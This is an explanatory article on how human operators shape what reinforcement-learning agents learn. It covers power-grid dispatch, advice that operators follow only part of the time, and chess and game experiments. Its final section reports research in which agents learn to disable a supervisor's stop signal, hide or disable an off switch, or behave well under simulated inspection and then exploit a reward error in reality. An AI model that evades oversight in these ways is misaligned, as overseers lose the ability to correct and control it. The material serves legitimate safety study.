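# Human-in-the-loop versus fully automated control: how a human operator changes what an AI agent learns

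## What is the difference between an agent that acts and an agent that suggests?

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about a situation and selects actions in pursuit of a goal. Under fully automated control, its decisions take effect without a person deciding on each one. Human-in-the-loop control requires a person, the operator, to decide on each action before it takes effect. Supervised autonomy, which some engineers call human-on-the-loop, is between the two, with the agent acting by itself while an operator watches and can step in. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes plans that span this whole range across railways, air traffic management and power grids.

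Whether an agent acts or only suggests affects what it learns, though people mostly argue about the choice in terms of safety or who answers for a mistake. Many agents learn from records of what followed their decisions, and an operator who decides whether to follow an agent's suggestions changes what those records contain.

### A dispatcher, an agent and some power lines

When a dispatcher in the control room of a high-voltage grid disconnects ("opens") a line, its current moves to the other available paths. Each line has a thermal limit. A line that carries too much current heats up and expands, and after a while protection equipment disconnects it automatically. Its current then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may also overload. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, warn that this kind of congestion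 can set off cascading failures and end in a large blackout.

As a remedy, dispatchers can change which lines connect to which, shift generation from one power station to another, limit consumption or draw on batteries. According to Mussi and colleagues, they still work out the remedy largely by hand, from experience, and check it in a simulator. Suppose we add an agent that can only open or close lines.

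Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents through rewards, describes such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by six parts, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same six. The state is the situation at one moment, which here means the current on each line, the position of every breaker, and the forecasts of demand and wind. The actions are what the agent can do in that state, such as opening a line, closing a line or doing nothing. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The reward is a number the agent receives at every step. A designer might subtract 1 for each five minutes in which some line runs above its limit, and 100 whenever protection equipment disconnects a line. The other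 two parts are a distribution of starting states and the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains everything from the past that helps predict what comes next. This assumption may not hold in a control room. For example, a dispatcher may know from a phone call that a repair crew will soon need a line, while the agent's measurements don't show it. Levine and colleagues describe a partially observed version of the MDP for such cases, in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state.

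A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a penalty one hour away counts for about 89 per cent of its size, and one a day away for less than 6 per cent. A designer who wants tomorrow's evening peak to influence today's switching has to choose a γ much closer to 1.

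The value function gives the expected return from a state when the agent follows a particular policy from there on. Its close relative, the action-value function Q(s, a), gives the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then goes on with the policy. The two fit together in one equation, in which V is the value function and s′ the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

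In an invented example, a line is slightly above its limit. Waiting gives an immediate reward of −1. There is then a 0.8 probability that demand falls and the overload ends, a state worth 0, and a 0.2 probability that the line disconnects, a state worth −50. Opening a neighbouring line gives an immediate reward of −2, because it wears the breaker and leaves the grid with less in reserve, and always leads to a state worth −4. The Q-value of waiting is −1 + 0.99 × (0.2 × −50) = −10.9, and that of opening is −2 + 0.99 × −4 = −5.96. Opening therefore has the better expected return, even though its immediate reward is worse.

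The agent has to estimate these figures by trial and error. All the standard methods share a loop in which the agent observes the state, acts, observes the reward and the next state, and uses that experience to adjust its policy. Q-learning, a long-established method, does this by adjusting an estimate in small steps. Suppose the agent's current estimate for opening the neighbouring line is −4. It opens the line, receives −2 and arrives in the state that it values at −4, which suggests a discounted total of −5.96. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to about −4.2, and repeated experience moves it further. Other methods adjust the policy directly, without a table of estimates, by making an action more probable when the return after it is higher than expected.

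In either case the agent must sometimes try actions that look inferior, or it will never find out that an estimate was wrong. This is hard to justify on a live grid, which is a strong reason to train in a simulator or from old records. A national grid also has far too many possible states to list in a table, so designers use neural networks to approximate the values. Even so, Mussi and colleagues list large infrastructures among the places where reinforcement learning struggles.

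Methods also differ in whose behaviour they learn from:

- On-policy learning uses data that the current policy has itself just produced. Each change to the policy calls for fresh experience, because the old data show the results of a rule that the agent no longer follows.
- Off-policy learning can also use data from other behaviour, such as earlier versions of the policy or the choices of a human dispatcher. The agent typically keeps this experience in a store, the replay buffer, and adds to it as it goes on acting.
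- Offline learning uses a fixed set of records, say five years of control-room logs, and the agent tries nothing out until training is over. That avoids dangerous experiments, but the agent then has no way to check its estimate for an action that the dispatchers in the logs never took.

### Four ways to share the decision

So far the agent has opened and closed the lines itself, but it could instead only suggest actions for the dispatcher to carry out. GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a real grid control room, works this way. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans for preventing congestion, with the advantages and drawbacks of each shown side by side. The dispatcher may carry out one of the plans, parts of two, or something else.

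An agent can also propose one action and carry it out only if the operator approves. Mussi and colleagues mention this kind of "management by consent" for airspace sectorisation, the job of dividing the sky into regions that controllers can handle. To the operator, this may feel much like receiving suggestions, but it produces quite different data. Each yes or no applies to one particular proposal, whereas a dispatcher given a list of plans may do something that resembles the second plan, two hours later, for reasons of their own.

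Under supervised autonomy, the agent acts unless the operator steps in, and timing becomes important. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still work, which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. If an overloaded line will disconnect in twenty minutes and the switching takes five, the last time to decide is minute fifteen. An agent that needs approval must send its proposal early enough for the dispatcher to study it before then, while a supervised agent can switch in the first minute. If the dispatcher does nothing, the log alone is not enough to tell whether they agreed or were busy with another alarm.

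In the remaining arrangement, the agent acts alone and people influence it only between decisions. In one of the railway designs that Mussi and colleagues describe, the system detects a disruption, decides how to reschedule the trains and carries out the decision. Supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the delay thresholds.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the executed action | What the agent observes | When the reward reaches it |
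|---|---|---|---|
| Agent suggests, operator executes (human-in-the-loop) | The operator, from the suggestions or from outside them | The later state of the grid; the operator's action only if a log links it to the suggestion | After the operator has acted, which may be hours later |
| Agent proposes, operator approves (human-in-the-loop) | The operator, by accepting or rejecting what the agent puts forward | The verdict, then the state of the grid | After the verdict and the switching; the verdict itself arrives sooner |
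| Agent acts, operator can intervene (supervised autonomy) | The agent, unless the operator overrides it | The state of the grid and any override | From the next step on, though after an override it reflects the operator's action |
| Agent acts alone (fully automated control) | The agent | The state of the grid after its own action | From the next step on, though some consequences take longer |

Other authors divide the range differently, and the labels can mislead. Leyli-abadi and colleagues count three forms of interaction, and their "full AI-based control" still has an operator, who uses automatic functions to complete a task and takes over detailed control when something fails. That is closer to what the table calls supervised autonomy.

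*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-step scale of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. GridOptions automates much of the analysis and none of the execution. These scales describe how work is divided between person and machine, but not what a learning agent learns afterwards. Two systems on the same step can learn different things, for instance because one logs the dispatcher's reasons for a refusal and the other doesn't.

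### Trainer or decision-maker

In machine learning, "human in the loop" often means that a person helps to train the agent, which is not what a grid engineer would mean by it. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) puts a program between the agent and its environment. Through this program, a human teacher can alter the states the agent sees, the rewards it receives or the actions that get through. The teacher might keep a household robot in simulation until it seems ready, or block a move that would wreck the furniture. Once the robot has learnt enough, the teacher can leave. For their experiments, Abel and colleagues wrote programs to act as the teacher, because a real person would have had an enormous amount of work and would have slowed the training down.

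In the other sense, the person makes decisions while the system is in use. The dispatcher plans to stay, and most of the dispatcher's decisions concern the grid and its customers, so any lesson for the agent is a by-product. One person can fill both roles. The mathematical framework of Abel and colleagues allows for a human who receives a proposed action and either accepts it or returns a different one, and a company may well retrain its agent on a year of such answers. But the roles differ in purpose, because a teacher chooses feedback for its effect on the learner, while a dispatcher responds to conditions such as a coming storm. From here on, human-in-the-loop refers to the person who decides during use.

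### What the operator changes

In reinforcement learning the environment includes everything that the agent cannot change at will. By that rule the dispatcher belongs to the agent's environment, along with the transformers and the weather. A little notation makes the consequence precise. Let u be the agent's proposal and a the action that actually happens on the grid. Let h(a | s, u) be the probability that the dispatcher carries out a after seeing proposal u in state s, and let T be the transition probabilities of the grid. The agent then faces these transition probabilities:

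P(s′ | s, u) = Σₐ h(a | s, u) · T(s′ | s, a)

When the agent acts alone, a always equals u, and P is T. When an operator decides which action to take, the agent faces a different MDP, even though the physical grid is the same. The operator changes the MDP's action, reward and environment.

When an agent only suggests, its proposal may not be the action that is executed. Suppose the agent recommends opening a line, the dispatcher waits, and the line drops out. If the log records only the proposal and the result, the failure will appear to result from an opening that never happened. A designer can treat the executed action as the agent's action, but the data is then off-policy because the dispatcher partly chose that action. Alternatively, the designer can treat the proposal as the action and let the agent learn transition probabilities P that include the dispatcher's response. The agent then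 learns which suggestions work with this dispatcher, and these may differ from the switching it would choose if it controlled the switch directly.

The reward becomes indirect because the agent's output affects it only through what the dispatcher does. It often comes later, and when the dispatcher ignores a suggestion, the agent gets no evidence of how that suggestion would have turned out. The dispatcher's approval is a new signal, which arrives quickly and is easy to record. If a designer uses approval as the reward, the agent learns to obtain it, and how well that serves the grid depends on the dispatcher's judgement.

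The environment changes because the operator learns too. The equation above treats h as fixed, but a dispatcher who works beside the agent for months finds out where it is reliable and where it fails. Mussi and colleagues want designers to encourage this, since operators need an accurate mental model of the agent to work with it well. Parasuraman and colleagues made the broader point in 2000 that automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of it. As the dispatcher changes, h drifts, and P with it, so the same proposal in the same state can have a different result in June than in January. An agent that trains on January's logs is therefore learning to advise a dispatcher who has since changed, partly because of the agent's advice.

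## Why is the best action not always the best advice?

Even when the dispatcher's habits stay fixed and the agent knows the grid perfectly, the agent should not always suggest what it would do if it controlled the switch itself. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) prove that such advice can produce worse results than no advice at all when one decision leads to another. For a single decision the advice does no harm, because a dispatcher who follows it takes the best action and one who ignores it is no worse off than before. The paper, published in *Management Science* in 2026, has a central example small enough to work through by hand.

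### Advice that people follow some of the time

The model takes an ordinary MDP and adds an operator with habits. The baseline policy, π_base, describes what the operator would do without the agent's advice. The adherence level, θ, is the probability that the operator follows a recommendation. An operator who doesn't follow it falls back on the baseline. What happens in the world is therefore a mixture, the effective policy:

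π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

Here π_alg is the agent's advice. An operator always complies when θ = 1 and never complies when θ = 0. This is a simple case of the dispatcher's response h in the previous section, because the operator either carries out the proposal or acts as if the agent had proposed nothing.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the π_alg with the highest return, which implicitly assumes that θ is 1. We can call the result the naive advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead look for the π_alg that gives π_eff the highest return, a problem they call the adherence-aware MDP.

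Their example has five states. The process starts in State 1, and nobody can leave State 4 or State 5.

| State | Reward per step | The operator's habit | The naive advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Go to State 3 | Go to State 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Go to State 5 | Go to State 4 |
| 3 | 0 | Go to State 4 | Go to State 5 |
| 4 | 1 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 0 | Stay | Stay |

In a hospital, State 2 might be a new treatment that doctors aren't used to prescribing. They would handle it badly, but without advice they never use it, so this does no harm.

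With a discount factor of 0.5, the operator's own route through State 3 to State 4 returns 0.5² + 0.5³ + … = 0.5. The naive advice goes through State 2 and collects an extra 0.5 × 0.1, so it returns 0.55 if the operator follows every step. In State 3, however, it recommends moving to the worthless State 5. A method that assumes perfect adherence can make this mistake without lowering the return it calculates, because an operator who always complies never reaches State 3.

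Now let the operator follow each recommendation with probability 0.9. Four routes are possible:

| Route | What the operator does | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 4 | Follows the advice twice | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 1 → 2 → 5 | Follows it, then reverts to habit | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1 → 3 → 5 | Keeps to habit, then follows the advice | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 → 3 → 4 | Keeps to habit twice | 0.01 | 0.5 |

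The average is 0.455. The operator would have done better with no advice at all, even though they followed nine recommendations in ten and the advice was optimal for someone who follows all of them. For any adherence level, the return of the naive advice is:

0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

This is below the baseline's 0.5 for every θ between 0 and 0.95. It is lowest, at about 0.27, when θ = 0.475, where half of all journeys end in State 5. The operator's habits and the naive advice each work if followed throughout, but switching from one to the other halfway causes problems.

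Grand-Clément and Pauphilet attribute the loss to the operator's bad habit in State 2, which the operator now reaches by following the advice. That explains one of the two bad routes in the table. On the other, the operator declines the first recommendation and then follows a careless one in State 3. If the designer changes that second recommendation to State 4, the return becomes 0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9) and the break-even point falls from 0.95 to 0.9. The preprint contains both thresholds, one for each set of advice. Below 0.9, the agent can do no better than recommend State 3 at the start, which the operator would have chosen anyway.

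### How far the result extends

The loss has no upper limit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any θ strictly between 0 and 1 and any number M, there is an MDP in which the naive advice returns at least M less than the baseline. The same five states are enough for the proof if the discount factor is close to 1, because State 5 is permanent and later steps spent there then carry nearly full weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the baseline returns about 98. Perfect adherence to the naive advice adds less than 0.1, while 90 per cent adherence subtracts about 17.6. The operator has to comply more than 99.9 per cent of the time for the advice to help.

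Finding the right advice is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP. The agent needs the value function V that satisfies

V(s) = max over u of [θ · Q(s, u) + (1 − θ) · Q(s, π_base)]

where Q is the action-value function that goes with V, and Q(s, π_base) is its value for the operator's habit. The second term doesn't depend on the advice, so the agent should recommend the action with the highest Q. Adherence affects the choice only through V, which reflects how things will go afterwards. The best advice is thus the best next step for someone who will go on following advice only some of the time.

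The equation also describes an ordinary MDP whose actions are recommendations. In this surrogate MDP, each transition probability is θ times the one for the recommended action plus (1 − θ) times the one for the baseline, and the rewards mix in the same way. Because this is an ordinary MDP, standard algorithms can solve it, and the best advice can be deterministic, with the agent always giving the same recommendation in the same state.

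An agent that adapts its advice to θ in this way never does worse than the baseline, since it can always recommend the baseline. Its return also never falls as adherence rises, whereas the return from the naive advice can. The best recommendations stay the same over a range of adherence levels and then switch, as they do at 0.9 in the repaired example. When adherence is close enough to perfect, the naive advice is always best.

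How often an operator must follow the agent for the naive advice to work well depends heavily on what the operator does the rest of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a machine that wears out and needs occasional repair. When the operator's habit was never to repair it, the naive advice was the best available if the operator followed it at least 88 per cent of the time (θ ≥ 0.88), but at lower levels it lost up to 13.3 per cent of the achievable return. When the operator at least repaired the machine after it broke, the largest loss was about 4 per cent. In a similar model of a patient's treatment, the largest loss was 6.5 per cent when the doctor's habit was always to give a low dose, and close to zero when it was always to give a high one. A designer who knows only that people follow the advice four times in five therefore can't tell whether the naive advice is safe.

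The opening argument does hold when decisions don't affect one another. If patients arrive independently and a treatment has no effect on who comes next, the same advice is best at every adherence level. The operator's refusals still worsen outcomes, but the agent can't reduce that loss by recommending something else.

Partial adherence can also help. Suppose that State 5 gives a reward of 2 per step instead of 0, while the habits and the advice stay as in the table. The operator now handles State 2 well but never goes there, and the agent has the right recommendation for State 3 but never sends anyone there. At a discount factor of 0.5, the return is 0.55 + (1 − θ)(θ − 0.05), which is higher than either policy achieves alone for any θ between 0.05 and 1. The return peaks at about 0.78 when θ = 0.525, compared with 0.5 for the operator alone and 0.55 for the advice alone. The best possible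 policy would return 1.05, so the combination is making up for faults in both the operator's habits and the agent's advice. In this model, it can never beat both policies if one of them is optimal.

### A test in chess

Chess suits this problem because programs can play it almost perfectly and billions of human games have been recorded. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing a move for a human player. The first picks the move that Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, ranks highest, which assumes near-perfect play from then on. The second, called Valuemax, picks the move with the best expected result if the player then continues to play as they normally would.

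In a chess position, one move might win by force, but only if the player then finds five difficult moves in a row, while another wins a pawn and simplifies the game. An engine would choose the forced win. But the simpler move is better advice for a beginner who would win six times in ten after playing it and only four times in ten after trying the forced win.

Valuemax picks the move with the highest Q_H(s, a), the expected result of making move a in position s and then following the human policy. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The benefit of stepping in is the difference between Q_H(s, a) and V_H(s), the expected result if the player chooses this move too, so help is worth most where that difference is largest. If the assistant can step in only once in a game, Valuemax is optimal because the player then plays the rest of the game alone, as Q_H assumes.

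The difficulty is predicting how a given person would continue. Narayanan and colleagues further trained an existing chess neural network on 256 million positions from the website Lichess, with the player's rating (a measure of playing strength) as one of its inputs. The resulting model predicts which move a player of a given rating would make and how the game would probably end.

They then took 500,000 positions from real games, 100,000 at each of five ratings, and simulated 64 continuations after each candidate move. Valuemax's move beat both the human's move and Stockfish's at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish was more than 2 percentage points of win rate for players rated 800, but only about 0.3 for players rated 2400. This fits the theory, since strong players come closer to the perfect play that the engine assumes. But the same model both chose Valuemax's moves and simulated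 the human play that followed, which favors Valuemax in the comparison.

Testing with people was therefore important, so the team recruited 20 players from chess clubs, who played 600 games in total. Each game began just after a human-like move, a Stockfish move or a Valuemax move, and the participant continued against the model under a short time limit. Among players rated below 2000, Valuemax did significantly better than both alternatives, and at the lowest level it led Stockfish by more than 35 percentage points. The team found no difference between Valuemax and Stockfish among the strongest players.

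Those large gains come from unusual positions. Narayanan and colleagues chose 100 positions in which they expected Valuemax to lead by at least 20 percentage points, because detecting a difference in ordinary ones might have taken tens of thousands of games. The simulations are therefore a better guide to the benefit in normal play, and they show a small one. The expected 20-point lead didn't appear among the strongest players, so the model wrongly predicted how they would play after the engine's moves. The experiment supports the idea that advice should suit the person who has to continue, but it doesn't measure what happens when people reject advice, because participants saw the board only after the recommended move.

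The advantage also reverses when the assistant steps in often. In simulations of whole games, Valuemax was ahead for players rated 800 when the assistant chose up to half of their moves, but for players rated 2400 it was ahead only up to about one move in twenty. Above those rates, Stockfish's moves gave better results. Valuemax is based on the assumption that the player continues alone. When help is frequent, that assumption is less accurate than Stockfish's assumption of strong play later on. The adherence-aware equation would use the value of the actual mixture of human and machine moves, but that value depends on the assistant's own future behaviour and is much harder to compute, so Valuemax uses the human value as an approximation.

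### Smaller advice, fewer options, or none

A designer can give people advice that is easier to follow instead of predicting how they will handle difficult advice. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2026) use an algorithm to produce simple tips, each a small change to what people already do, on the premise that people adopt small changes more readily. The algorithm compares records of human play with the choices of an optimal agent and picks the change with the largest expected benefit. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the tips improved people's performance in Overcooked, a game about running a kitchen.

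Narayanan and colleagues object that the method values each change as if the person would play optimally afterwards. In the five-state example, the most useful single tip under that assumption is to go to State 2, but someone who adopts that tip and changes nothing else goes on to State 5 and gets a return of 0.05 instead of 0.5. The kitchen results suggest that such failures don't always matter in practice, but the method has no built-in protection against them. They are also hard to check for in general. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if people adopt a policy in only a limited number of states, and nobody knows which, even approximating the worst-case return within a certain accuracy is computationally intractable.

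Another approach is to remove the worst options and let the person choose among the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a forest fire game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile while the rest may spread, and the final score is the number of healthy tiles left. An AI agent scores every available action between 0 and 1, and the player can choose only actions whose scores are within a set margin of the best one, apart from a small random adjustment. The player can choose any action when the margin is 1, while a margin of 0 means the agent in effect plays alone.

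1,600 people played ten games each. The best margin was around 0.1, and with it players earned about 30 per cent more reward than players without help. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so they lost about 30 per cent fewer tiles. More surprisingly, they also did 2.3 per cent better than the agent, which was far better than unaided players. People evidently improved on the agent's choices when they chose among good options, although they did badly when they chose among all of them.

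Straitouri and colleagues search for the best margin without testing every value, using the fact that the expected reward changes smoothly with the margin. Their algorithm tries the middle of each interval, drops the intervals that do clearly worse than the best, and divides the rest in half. They use one margin for all states, and they acknowledge that a toy game is weak evidence for real tasks.

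Narrowing the options would solve the five-state problem, because the operator can safely go to State 2 if the system blocks the way from there to State 5. But the system must have the power to forbid actions, as it did when players couldn't select a tile it had ruled out. An operator who must be free to do something else, as a dispatcher usually must, can ignore a narrowed list just as they can ignore any other advice.

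*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) also gives the agent a "defer" action, which leaves the decision to the person. The agent receives a fixed penalty, β, each time it gives advice, so it advises only when the expected benefit is large enough. Specifically, if the best policy under this penalty gives advice in some state, then giving that advice and advising optimally afterward is worth at least β more than leaving the person alone for the rest of the episode. A user who finds β hard to set can instead cap the number of interventions per episode.

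An agent of this kind may stay silent because the person is already doing well, or because the person is doing badly but is unlikely to listen. Chen and colleagues tried the method on a version of the game *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird collects stars and must avoid walls. A simulated player who chased stars got advice mainly where there were walls, while a more cautious one, who avoided walls, got it mainly where there were stars to collect. All the players in these tests were programs whose habits and adherence the researchers had set, so the tests don't show whether people listen more readily to an adviser who speaks less often.

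### Learning how often people follow advice

All of this assumes some knowledge of θ, which nobody can simply look up. A log that links recommendations to executed actions allows an estimate, but simply counting matches exaggerates θ, because operators sometimes do the recommended thing out of habit. Suppose that dispatchers used to open a certain line in 60 per cent of cases, and that they now open it in 80 per cent of the cases in which the agent recommends it. If b is the old rate and m the new one, the model implies m = θ + (1 − θ)b, so:

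θ = (m − b) / (1 − b) = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

The dispatchers appear to follow the advice 80 per cent of the time, but they depend on it only half the time. If they had always opened the line, the formula would divide by zero, and no amount of data would reveal θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out this difficulty, which means that an agent learns about adherence only where its advice differs from the operator's habits.

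Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by defining adherence as the probability that the person takes the recommended action for whatever reason. This probability can be estimated directly by counting, and it can vary by state and action. When θ is unknown, their algorithm starts by assuming that people follow all advice. It plans the best advice for that case, tries it for one episode, and lowers its estimate as refusals come in, always keeping to the upper end of what the data allow. The advice falls short of the optimum by more than ε in at most on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The bound for a comparable general-purpose method is larger by a factor of H. Chen and colleagues attribute their smaller bound to the fact that the best achievable return never falls as adherence rises, so an optimistic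 estimate of θ is enough to give an optimistic estimate of the return. The algorithm must know everything else in advance, including how the environment works and what the person does without advice.

Q-learning doesn't need that knowledge, because it can run directly on the surrogate MDP, with recommendations as its actions. In the five-state example with the repaired advice and θ = 0.8, the estimated value of recommending State 2 at the start settles at 0.46 and that of recommending State 3 at 0.5, so the agent learns to recommend State 3 without estimating θ. Q-learning does need more experience, and Chen and colleagues cite a bound of order H⁴SA/ε² for model-free methods such as this. The agent can also acquire an incentive to work around the operator.

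Both approaches learn from people who are receiving advice that may still be bad. An agent that starts from θ = 1 would open with the naive advice, which does harm in the five-state example. For a system that has to work from the first day, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend the opposite assumption. They prove that if the designer knows only that θ lies within some range, planning for the lowest value in the range gives the best guaranteed return. But planning this way misses some opportunities. For example, a designer who knows that θ is between 0.85 and 1 would recommend the operator's usual route and give up the 0.05 that a fully compliant operator could have gained. It makes sense to start with a high θ in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm, and with a low one in a hospital.

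### Operators who have reasons

Dispatchers reject a suggestion because they know something the machine doesn't, want something different or distrust the machine, so a model that treats refusal as random, with a fixed probability, seems wrong.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet reply that the model treats refusals as random because the agent can't see the reasons for them, not because people act at random. A model built on one reason, such as distrust of algorithms, would go wrong wherever operators had a different reason. If the reasons depend on things the agent can see, as when doctors overrule it more often for critically ill patients, θ can take a different value in each state and the same methods still apply. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also consider the worst case, an operator who chooses when to comply so as to do the most damage, but whose probability of compliance never falls below θ.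 The best advice is the same for this hostile operator as for the random one.

That is a good answer to the worry that refusals might do more harm than the model allows, but it works less well when operators differ from one another. The random version of the model assumes that an operator decides afresh at every step whether to follow the advice. If instead half of all doctors always follow the advice and half never do, then in the original five-state example the followers get 0.55 and the others 0.5, so the naive advice raises the average to 0.525. With the same average adherence of 0.5, the formula gives 0.275. A designer who knows only the average θ therefore can't tell whether the advice helps or harms without also knowing whether each operator wavers or different operators hold different views. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet list the case where an operator's disposition is random but lasting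 as an open one.

The model also leaves out cases where the person is right to refuse advice. An agent's advice might be wrong one time in ten, and a dispatcher might reject one suggestion in ten. If the rejections are unrelated to the errors, nine out of ten wrong suggestions still go through, and most rejections discard good advice. If the dispatcher has heard from the repair crew and rejects exactly the wrong suggestions, none of the errors reach the grid. The adherence level is 0.9 in both cases. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet accept that a richer model, in which the person and the algorithm each have only some of the information, could show benefits that theirs can't. They also cite a field experiment in which merchants who overrode a forecasting tool lowered profits on average but raised them for newer products, about which the tool had little data.

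## What does an agent learn when a person overrides it?

An operator can turn down an agent's advice, but under supervised autonomy an operator who disagrees has to override the agent by replacing its action with another. After many overrides, the agent may have learnt to avoid them, or it may behave as though they had never happened. The outcome depends largely on the formula that updates the agent's estimates and on which action the log records as the agent's.

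### A model of the overridden agent

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe the situation with a modified-action Markov decision process, or MAMDP. It is an ordinary MDP with one extra part, a function that gives the probability of each executed action a:

P_A(a | π, s)

Here s is the state and π is the agent's policy. If nobody interferes, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s) and the MAMDP is an ordinary MDP. Langlois and Everitt call the agent's own rule the virtual policy and the actual behaviour that results the empirical policy. The adherence-aware model of the previous section is a simple case where the empirical policy mixes the agent's choices with the operator's habits at a fixed rate. Narayanan and colleagues reverse the roles by having the chess program override the player.

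The executed action can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states. The model therefore covers a supervisor who runs the agent in a simulator or inspects its neural network before letting it act. It also covers changes to the action that no person makes, such as when a worn motor can no longer make certain movements.

An invented example shows how much the learning method matters. A delivery robot at a junction can take a long route or a short one. The long route is worth 8, which is 10 minus 2 for the extra time. The short route is worth 10 if the robot completes it, but half the time a supervisor stops the robot at a crossing, and the trip is worth 0. The robot can also disable the stop signal before it sets out, which lowers the trip's value by 1. Rewards are not discounted.

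In reward maximisation, each complete policy is scored by the total reward that follows it. Evolution strategies work this way, trying many slightly different policies and moving towards the ones that scored higher. The robot averages 5 on the short route and 8 on the long one, so it takes the long route if it can't disable the signal. If it can, it disables the signal and takes the short route, for a total of 9. It would do this even if disabling the signal reduced its reward by anything up to 2.

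Q-learning, which aims at what Langlois and Everitt call Bellman optimality, builds its estimates one step at a time. At the crossing, the robot can continue or stop. When the supervisor stops it, the log records "stop", so the result changes only the estimate for stopping. The estimate for continuing changes only when the robot continues, so it settles at 10. At the junction, Q-learning values the short route by the best action available at the crossing, so that estimate is also 10. The robot therefore keeps choosing the short route and does not disable the signal, because disabling it would bring only 9. Its actual average is 5, the worst result of the three.

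Sarsa, another long-established method, estimates value from the next action instead of the best one. With a supervisor present, "the next action" can mean two things, which give two different algorithms. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, so it values the short route at 10, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was executed. It averages the stops with the crossings and values the route at 5, so the agent avoids the supervisor.

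The update targets show where the methods part. In each one, r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ the next action.

| Objective and algorithm | Update target | Adapts to overrides? | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation (evolution strategies) | None for single steps; the total return of a whole policy | Yes, both now and later | Disable the signal, then take the short route |
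| Bellman optimality (Q-learning) | r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) | No | Short route, signal left on |
| Virtual policy value (virtual Sarsa) | r + γ · Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the agent's policy | No | Short route, signal left on |
| Empirical policy value (empirical Sarsa) | r + γ · Q(s′, a′), with a′ the action executed next | Only to later ones | Disable the signal, then take the short route |

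Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the underlying MDP, which has no overrides, if every action keeps occurring in every state. The proof for virtual Sarsa also assumes that the agent comes to choose its highest-rated action every time. Both proofs cover only agents that store a separate value for each pair of state and action, which excludes agents that use neural networks.

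Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they have none. In a small counterexample, the supervisor replaces action 3 with a bad action only if the agent is certain to choose action 3. Action 3 looks best as long as the agent might choose something else, but once the agent is certain to choose it, the replacement makes it look worse than action 1, so no policy is stable.

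### Avoiding the supervisor, or passing inspection

An agent that adapts to overrides can reduce them in two ways. It can move to states with less supervision, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the reason to do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also shape its policy so that the supervisor overrides it less in its current state, for example by having a network that looks harmless on inspection but isn't. They call the reason to do this an adversarial policy incentive.

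They derive both incentives from influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what. An incentive exists only if the supervisor's rule affects the reward through something the agent's choice also affects. Reward maximisation creates both incentives. Empirical Sarsa creates only the incentive to change states, because it accounts for overrides from the next step on but picks its current action as if it were certain to be carried out. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa create neither.

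Langlois and Everitt built a task in which the designer has made a mistake in the reward. The agent chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. In simulation, completing the job earns 0 and exploiting the mistake earns 1. In reality, completing the job earns 2 and exploiting the mistake earns 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the mistake, the supervisor aborts the real job, with a penalty of 3.

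Each algorithm trained in 100 separate runs of ten million steps and reached the same policy each time. The average returns below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
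| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the job | Exploits | 2.7 |

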